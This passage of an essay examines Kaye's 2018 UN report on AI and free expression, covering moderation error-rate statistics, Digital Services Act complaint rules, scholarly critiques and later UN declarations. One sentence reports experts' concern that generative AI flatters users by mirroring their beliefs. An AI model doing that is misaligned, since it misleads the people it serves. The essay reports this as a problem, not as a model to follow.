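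A hypothetical example shows how much an outsider can learn from removal figures. In six months, a platform's AI removes 1,000,000 posts. Users contest 50,000 of the removals, and the platform restores 20,000 posts.

Users contested 50,000 removals, and 20,000 of those were reversed. This 40% reversal rate makes the system look much worse than the 2% of all removals known to be errors. Neither figure is the true error rate, because nobody has rechecked the 950,000 removals that users did not contest. The error rate would be 2% if all of those were correct, and 40% if they were wrong as often as the contested ones. The true rate may well lie in between, since people are probably more likely to complain when they think the platform is wrong, but it can't be calculated from the published figures.

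An auditor could estimate the error rate by drawing 1,000 of the million removals at random and asking qualified reviewers to judge them without seeing the machine's score. If the reviewers found 80 mistakes, the estimated error rate would be 8%, plus or minus about 1.7 percentage points. The platform would have wrongly removed about 80,000 posts, four times as many as it restored. The auditor would need larger samples to compare languages or groups, and a separate sample of posts left online to find violations the system had missed.

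People can't contest a removal they don't know about, so a platform can improve its figures by not notifying users. If the hypothetical platform notified only half the affected users, it might receive 25,000 complaints and restore 10,000 posts. Its known errors would fall to 1% of removals, even though its decisions would be no more accurate.

Kaye does not ask for an error rate based on a random sample. The Digital Services Act comes closer, because it requires platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation (article 15). Their usefulness depends on how a company defines accuracy. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reported 27.8 million removals in the first half of 2025 and an accuracy rate of 99.2%. If that means 99.2% of the removals were correct, about 222,000 were wrong.

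TikTok's complaint figures for the following six months are less flattering. A Danish government study, Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (2026), found that the company received about 2.5 million complaints a month from EU users about its moderation and wholly or partly reversed its decision in 46% of cases, or roughly 6.9 million times over the period. These reversals cover all kinds of moderation decisions, including limits on visibility, so they do not directly contradict the accuracy rate, but they do show that such a rate means little until the company explains what it counted.

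The same study reports that TikTok makes 293,050 decisions a month per million users on its own initiative and receives 14,093 complaints. These figures suggest that users contest about 5% of decisions and win in about 2%, almost exactly as on the invented platform. But the study warns against comparing complaints with total decisions, because TikTok does not publish that total. The 293,050 figure leaves out some decisions, such as those prompted by users' reports, so the real percentages are probably lower.

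In its latest EU report, TikTok said it removed about 104 million uploads from January to June 2026, 94.1% of them (around 98 million) automatically, without human review, according to Social Media Today (2026). The total is nearly four times the figure for a year earlier, but some of the rise may come from a change in counting, since platforms switched to standard EU reporting templates in July 2025. TikTok had 3,738 human moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in its October 2024 report.

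Even the standard templates leave large gaps. Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati found that eight social networks filed about 240 million decisions from the second half of 2025 under vague "other" categories, including 91% of Snapchat's decisions and 70% of Facebook's. Outsiders also know less about what platforms promote than about what they remove. The Digital Services Act gives researchers access to some platform data, but in October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta were not providing adequate access (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025)).

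### Complaints and human review

Kaye argues that companies should remedy the harm their AI systems cause and have a person review each complaint (paras. 60 and 70). He notes that companies were starting to automate complaint handling too, which could leave a user appealing an automated decision to another automated system (para. 41). He also says companies should publish how often people complain and how well the remedies work.

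Article 20 of the Digital Services Act gives users a free internal complaint procedure and forbids platforms from deciding complaints by automation alone. Users can also take a dispute to an independent settlement body. The European Commission reports that, since the Act began to apply, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally, or about 50 million. Settlement bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Because people choose which decisions to contest, neither percentage shows how often platforms make mistakes overall.

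Reversals also depend on the type of content. On Snapchat, users appealed 12,246 of 61,774 enforcement actions over suspected child abuse imagery in 2025, and Snap overturned 8.26% of those it reviewed. Some of the overturned decisions may not have been mistakes, because Snap also reverses a decision if its policy has since changed.

It is hard to check whether people review the complaints. Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati could not tell from the companies' reports whether people or algorithms handled them. Instagram took a median of 12 minutes per complaint, and X took more than four days. The companies' argument that they have too much material for people to check is weaker for complaints. TikTok's 2.5 million monthly complaints come to about 680 for each of its EU moderators, or around 30 per working day, which would be a substantial but not impossible extra workload.

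A right to complain also does little good if people can't use it. The European Commission has preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram do not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively. Kaye asks for "timely" review but doesn't set a deadline or discuss compensation. If a platform restored a candidate's video the day after an election, it would correct its mistake but undo little of the harm.

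### How much regulation Kaye wanted

Kaye also asks states to keep the market for AI competitive (para. 64). They could do this by regulating monopolies and requiring services to be interoperable, so that people can switch without losing contact with those on the old service. He supports network neutrality, under which internet providers treat all traffic alike, and a similar rule for devices. The EU's Digital Markets Act covers some of this by requiring the largest messaging services to interoperate with rivals that request it. Competition could give users an alternative to a feed they dislike, but companies that all earn money from attention may offer similar feeds.

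Two parts of Kaye's advice on regulating AI itself are in tension. In paragraph 42 he is wary of a comprehensive AI law, which he thinks could be too strict or too loose for such a fast-changing field, and he leans towards rules for particular sectors or existing law. In paragraph 63 he asks states to pursue schemes requiring businesses to carry out impact assessments and audits. A state could do both by imposing these duties one sector at a time, roughly as the Digital Services Act does for online platforms. But paragraph 63 is not limited to any sector, and a state that required assessments and audits of every company's AI would need something close to the general law he warned against.

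The AI Act is that kind of law, and its delayed start somewhat supports his caution. The Digital Services Act's assessments and audits are already in force, while the AI Act gives public bodies until December 2027 to start assessing how high-risk systems affect people's rights. Political pressure, as well as the AI Act's breadth, could also explain the delay. EDRi attributes the outcome of the Omnibus negotiations to intense pressure from industry, Germany and their allies in the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, and a narrower law could have met the same resistance.

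## How governments, campaigners and scholars responded

Kaye presented the AI report on 22 October 2018 to the Third Committee, the General Assembly committee that deals with human rights. He began his speech with the deaths of 44 reporters that year, the US president's attacks on the media, repression in Nicaragua, and attempts by Iran and Russia to shut down the messaging app Telegram. The Saudi columnist Jamal Khashoggi had disappeared earlier that month, and Kaye discussed the growing pressure on journalists in UN News' *In a ‘difficult year’ for freedom of expression* (2018). The United Nations' *Women, Girls With Disabilities Denied Sexual Health Rights, Third Committee Expert Stresses* (2018) summarizes the whole day's meeting, and its introduction covers Kaye's remarks on repression but leaves out AI.

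Kaye argued that people cannot tell how platforms spread, restrict and target information. He asked companies to let users inspect data on trends in what the companies' systems display, and warned that AI would be "ineffective and dangerous" if developers did not deal with discrimination.

The UN describes ten statements by states, three of which concerned journalists. The United States called for an end to impunity for attacks on them, the European Union asked how states could protect them, and Tajikistan reported that one journalist, Khayrullo Mirsaidov, was out of jail. Most of the others were about technology. Switzerland raised perhaps the hardest problem when it noted that filters can remove material that is legal but "inappropriate" and asked how to resolve the tension between those two standards. Kaye argues in his reports that a platform should justify such removals under the three-part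 test, a proposal that scholars later disputed.

The United Kingdom asked how to guarantee that consent is genuinely informed. This was awkward for Kaye, who had written that AI makes consent meaningless in practice. Mexico asked how states could help create a regulatory framework for private companies' use of AI. His written advice on this was conflicting. South Africa asked how to deal with AI under the international laws governing cyberspace, a subject that human rights law only partly covers.

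In reply, Kaye said that many states would use AI that private companies had built, so they needed to understand it. He added that think tanks and civil society had done much of the research on discrimination and should take part in the discussions. He left open when someone harmed by a discriminatory system could claim compensation. The UN recorded no direct answer to the British or Mexican questions.

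### Campaigners and companies

EDRi's article mostly summarizes the report and picks out four tools for overseeing AI: impact assessments before, during and after use; outside audits and consultation; notice and consent; and effective remedies. In places EDRi was firmer than Kaye. It wrote that personalization "has been shown to reinforce biases", although Kaye's wording was tentative and his evidence thin. It also read him as saying that companies cannot use ethics as an excuse to neglect "binding and enforceable" regulation, but the responsibilities he listed for companies are voluntary unless a state makes them law.

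The best-known company responses concern the companion report's proposal that platforms base their content rules on human rights law. In *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation* (2021), the legal scholar evelyn douek cites statements by Twitter's Jack Dorsey, Facebook and Apple as signs that companies were accepting the idea. Dorsey made his statement on 10 August 2018, almost three weeks before the AI report's date, so he cannot have been responding to that report. Facebook made its statement in September 2019. In August 2020 Facebook followed a government order to block access in Thailand to a million-member group that criticized the king, but it invoked human rights law when it said it would challenge the order.

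Meta, Facebook's parent company, adopted a corporate human rights policy in 2021. *A Third-World Critique of the Human Rights-Based Approach to Content Moderation* (Ayalew, 2024) quotes the company as being "committed to respecting human rights as set out in" the Guiding Principles, including the rights in the Covenant. This is close to the public commitment Kaye asked for in paragraph 21, but it is too general for an outsider to use in judging whether a particular classifier or feed meets the standard. Much of the scholarly dispute is about whether such commitments change anything.

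### Whether the law constrains companies

Paragraph 47 of the AI report adopts the companion report's framework, so objections to that framework affect both reports. Sander's *Freedom of Expression in the Age of Online Platforms* divides a human rights approach to moderation into three parts: the rules on what people may post, the transparency and oversight of the process, and the procedures and remedies for users. Most of the AI report's recommendations concern process and remedies, so an objection that applies only to the rules doesn't affect them.

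A sympathetic critic, douek accepts that human rights law gives companies and their critics a shared vocabulary and may be the least bad option available. She asks whether the law would ever compel a platform to adopt a policy it would otherwise have rejected. In easy cases the law adds little, because Facebook should know without a treaty that incitement to genocide is wrong. In hard cases, she argues, the law usually permits several answers, so the company can choose the one it already preferred.

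Upload filters are one of her examples. The EU's Court of Justice has held that European law allows them in certain cases and may even require them, but the American Convention on Human Rights forbids restraining speech before publication. The Covenant's monitoring body had not ruled on the matter when she wrote, so the only guidance under the Covenant was the views of experts such as Kaye. Nudity raises a different problem. Between April and June 2020, Facebook removed 35.7 million items for adult nudity, most of which a state could not lawfully have banned. A platform that had to carry all of it would be a very different service, so companies must depart from the standard for states, but the law does not specify how far.

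Kaye had answered part of this in a 2019 essay, arguing that companies have "ample jurisprudence to draw from" in the decisions of regional courts, national courts in democracies and UN bodies. But the conflict over filters arises in the regional bodies. In a 2019 report on hate speech, Kaye conceded that companies are in no position to assess threats to national security and public order, and that restrictions on those grounds should follow a legal order from a state. A company that removes a suspected terrorist video on its own initiative would need a different justification, such as protecting the rights of others.

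Di Stefano (2024) gives a better reply in *The “Limits” of International Human Rights Law in Content Moderation*, arguing that all international law develops through interpretation. For example, interpreters have lowered the threshold for conduct that counts as torture and extended protection for LGBT people. Vague law can therefore become more definite, which is a good reason to keep the framework but gives little help to a company writing a rule this month. It also matters who does the interpreting. Peter Kooijmans's reading of torture took hold because it was confirmed by later rapporteurs and courts, which, unlike the companies, had no advertising business to protect. Di Stefano suspects that many complaints about the law being indeterminate stem from doubts about who may interpret it.

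The indeterminacy objection mostly concerns rules on what people may say. But douek also complains that companies can gain legitimacy with little effort by using the language of human rights, and this applies directly to the AI report's impact assessments. Facebook commissioned assessments of its effects in several developing countries. The four it had released when she wrote were together shorter and shallower than its civil rights audit for the United States. In response to them, Facebook promised more staff and better language support, which she considers common sense, with no timetable for the next steps and no follow-up.

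The outside testing and independent audits that Kaye recommended would partly address the problem, but a company can ignore both if they are voluntary. The example therefore supports making these duties enforceable, as the EU has done for large platforms, more than it supports abandoning assessments.

Her third complaint is about scale. Advocates of human rights law often expect an independent person to consider each case. She thinks this is probably impossible for platforms that handle billions of posts, even if only for appeals. She would rather accept that errors are inevitable and decide which kinds a system should risk. Kaye had anticipated the cost objection in the companion report, where he suggested companies could share solutions such as an industry-wide ombudsman.

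Platforms in the EU now handle very large numbers of appeals, but outsiders cannot tell how carefully people review them. Only part of the AI report depends on reviewing individual decisions. Its other measures, including audits, impact assessments and published removal figures, examine a system as a whole, which is the approach she favours.

### Who decides

Dvoskin (2023), in *Expert Governance of Online Speech*, objects that Kaye's framework gives power to human rights experts while appearing to give it to the public. If international law already expresses the world's shared values, a company need only consult someone qualified to interpret that law, rather than ask its users what they want.

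Dvoskin's main example is a 2021 decision by the Oversight Board, the independent body that Facebook created to review its moderation. Facebook had deleted a video of two adults in blackface as Zwarte Piet, a figure from Dutch folklore. The Board said that international law would not let a state impose a general ban on blackface, but found that Facebook had met its human rights responsibilities in adopting one. It relied on expert reports to conclude that such images cause "objective harm" and not merely "subjective offense". In her view, the Board was making policy while presenting its choice as a legal requirement.

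The two findings are less contradictory than they sound, because the Board was discussing bans that a state enforces with criminal or civil penalties, which are much harsher than deleting a video. Even so, the Covenant did not settle how free a company should be to set stricter rules than a state. The Board had to decide that, and Dvoskin notes that the Board acknowledged the opposite result was possible.

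She also argues that the Guiding Principles were never meant to make companies align their content policies with international law, and that Kaye and others read this into them. Di Stefano responds that companies can't respect human rights without consulting the treaties that define them. The treaties are a starting point, and companies may apply them differently from states. This argument justifies using the Covenant, but not Kaye's proposal that platforms follow the same standards of legality, necessity and legitimacy that bind states.

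Dvoskin's worry about experts also applies to the audits and impact assessments Kaye wants, since experts would have to conduct them. Kaye's best answer is the public consultation he recommends, but the results would not be binding, so the experts and the company would keep the final say. Publishing the audits would at least give users evidence to support their objections. Without published audits, specialists would still make the decisions, but they would all work for the platform.

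### Whose human rights law

Ayalew, who studies African human rights law, objects that the approach treats rights as belonging mainly to individuals and neglects communities. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights also protects the rights of peoples, including the right to development, and sets out individuals' duties to their communities (articles 27 to 29). He wants moderators to weigh these duties and the effect of a post on the whole community, particularly in cases of hate speech.

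This is an objection to rules on speech, and Ayalew admits that his alternative is only broadly defined. The Covenant already gives communities some protection, because states may restrict speech to protect the rights of others and must prohibit incitement to ethnic hatred. His proposal would go further by letting communal duties count in deciding which restrictions are appropriate. That might help a platform act sooner against ethnic incitement, but a government could also cite a duty to the community to justify silencing its critics. Any such approach would need the three-part test, or something as strict, to guard against this.

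Ayalew's complaint that platforms overlook African law is stronger, but it applies more to Meta than to Kaye. Meta's policy cites the main UN treaties and a declaration on labour rights but no African instrument. Kaye's 2019 essay listed the emerging case law of African regional courts among the sources companies should use. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights has also endorsed a version of Kaye's approach. Ayalew himself reports that the Commission, in its 2019 declaration on freedom of expression, expects platforms to build human rights into their moderation processes.

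His criticism about language matters most for the AI report. Platforms do not publish their community standards in most local African languages, and Facebook did not say how its 15,000 moderators were divided between countries. A notice or an appeal procedure is useless to someone who can't read it. Kaye asked companies to consult people before introducing a system in a new country and to disclose where it is known to fail, so these are failures to follow Kaye's recommendations more than flaws in them.

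### What later UN experts kept and changed

On 24 October 2025, Kaye's successor, Irene Khan, and the free expression experts of three regional bodies adopted the *Joint Declaration on AI, Freedom of Expression and Media Freedom*, which the OSCE published. They did not cite Kaye's report, A/73/348, and recalled only earlier joint declarations, so similarities do not prove that they drew on it. One of the four was the African Commission's expert, which suggests that the basic framework is acceptable to at least one African institution. The declaration also calls for AI models that support minority languages.

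The four experts keep much of Kaye's structure. They treat freedom of opinion as absolute, apply the three-part test to restrictions on expression, and ask for transparency, outside scrutiny and remedies. They are firmer about regulation than Kaye, who was wary of a comprehensive AI law. They say states should require companies to investigate the human rights effects of AI at every stage of its life cycle, and governments should make such investigations a condition of buying it.

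The experts also cover generative AI, which can produce deepfakes and disinformation and flatter users by mirroring their beliefs. They address problems that barely existed in 2018, such as AI companies training models on journalists' work without permission and AI search tools coming between news organizations and their readers. They extend responsibilities to investors and are alarmed by how much influence a few large companies have over AI research, standards and policy.

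They want a specific time limit for reviewing complaints, where Kaye asked only for "timely" review. But Kaye wanted a person to review each complaint, and they ask companies to offer human oversight only when a case needs closer attention to context or the penalty is severe. This is more realistic for a large platform, though the company would presumably decide which cases qualify, perhaps using the same software that made the original mistake.

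The experts' declaration goes further than Kaye on freedom of opinion, a subject he had left largely open. It states that AI intrudes on this absolute right wherever it "undermines human autonomy or creativity". The experts do not define either term. Read literally, the sentence could cover a writing assistant that makes its users less inventive, which is very different from the coercion in earlier cases.

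Khan returned to these issues in her final report, A/HRC/62/67, in June 2026. According to CADE's *UN Special Rapporteur addresses state and corporate power* (2026), she kept the requirement that restrictions be lawful, necessary and proportionate, and called for independent regulation and stronger data protection. GICJ says she also recommended human rights impact assessments and more transparent algorithms. Like Kaye, she covered recommendation, moderation and targeted advertising, and added generative AI.

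Khan departs further from Kaye in how she describes power. Kaye worried that states would hand censorship to companies. According to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Special Rapporteur Warns of ‘Crisis of Expression’*, Khan warned of a "crisis of expression" as the power of states and dominant technology companies converges. She also criticized Washington's efforts to influence how other countries regulate AI and technology companies, as Dawn's *Freedom of expression ‘shrinking dangerously’* reports. If she is right, this is a serious problem for Kaye's recommendations, because many of them rely on governments to make companies submit to audits and assessments, and a government that benefits from a company's power has less reason to do so.

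States had more to say about regulation in 2026 than in 2018, when Mexico asked how to create a framework for private AI. The EU could now point to two laws of its own. Other states were hostile to Khan's findings. India told the Council that some of them reflected persistent biases and that states needed tools against cybercrime and child exploitation. China rejected her findings on Hong Kong's national security law and said that freedom of expression should not be a pretext for undermining security.

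Less than three weeks later, on 6 July, the Council unanimously adopted a resolution on freedom of expression. It calls on governments to ensure that measures protecting national security and public order respect "lawfulness, legitimacy, necessity and proportionality", according to Media Rights Agenda's *Landmark UN Human Rights Council Resolution* (2026). States evidently agree more easily on the wording of the three-part test than on what it permits, which is the weakness Douek identified.
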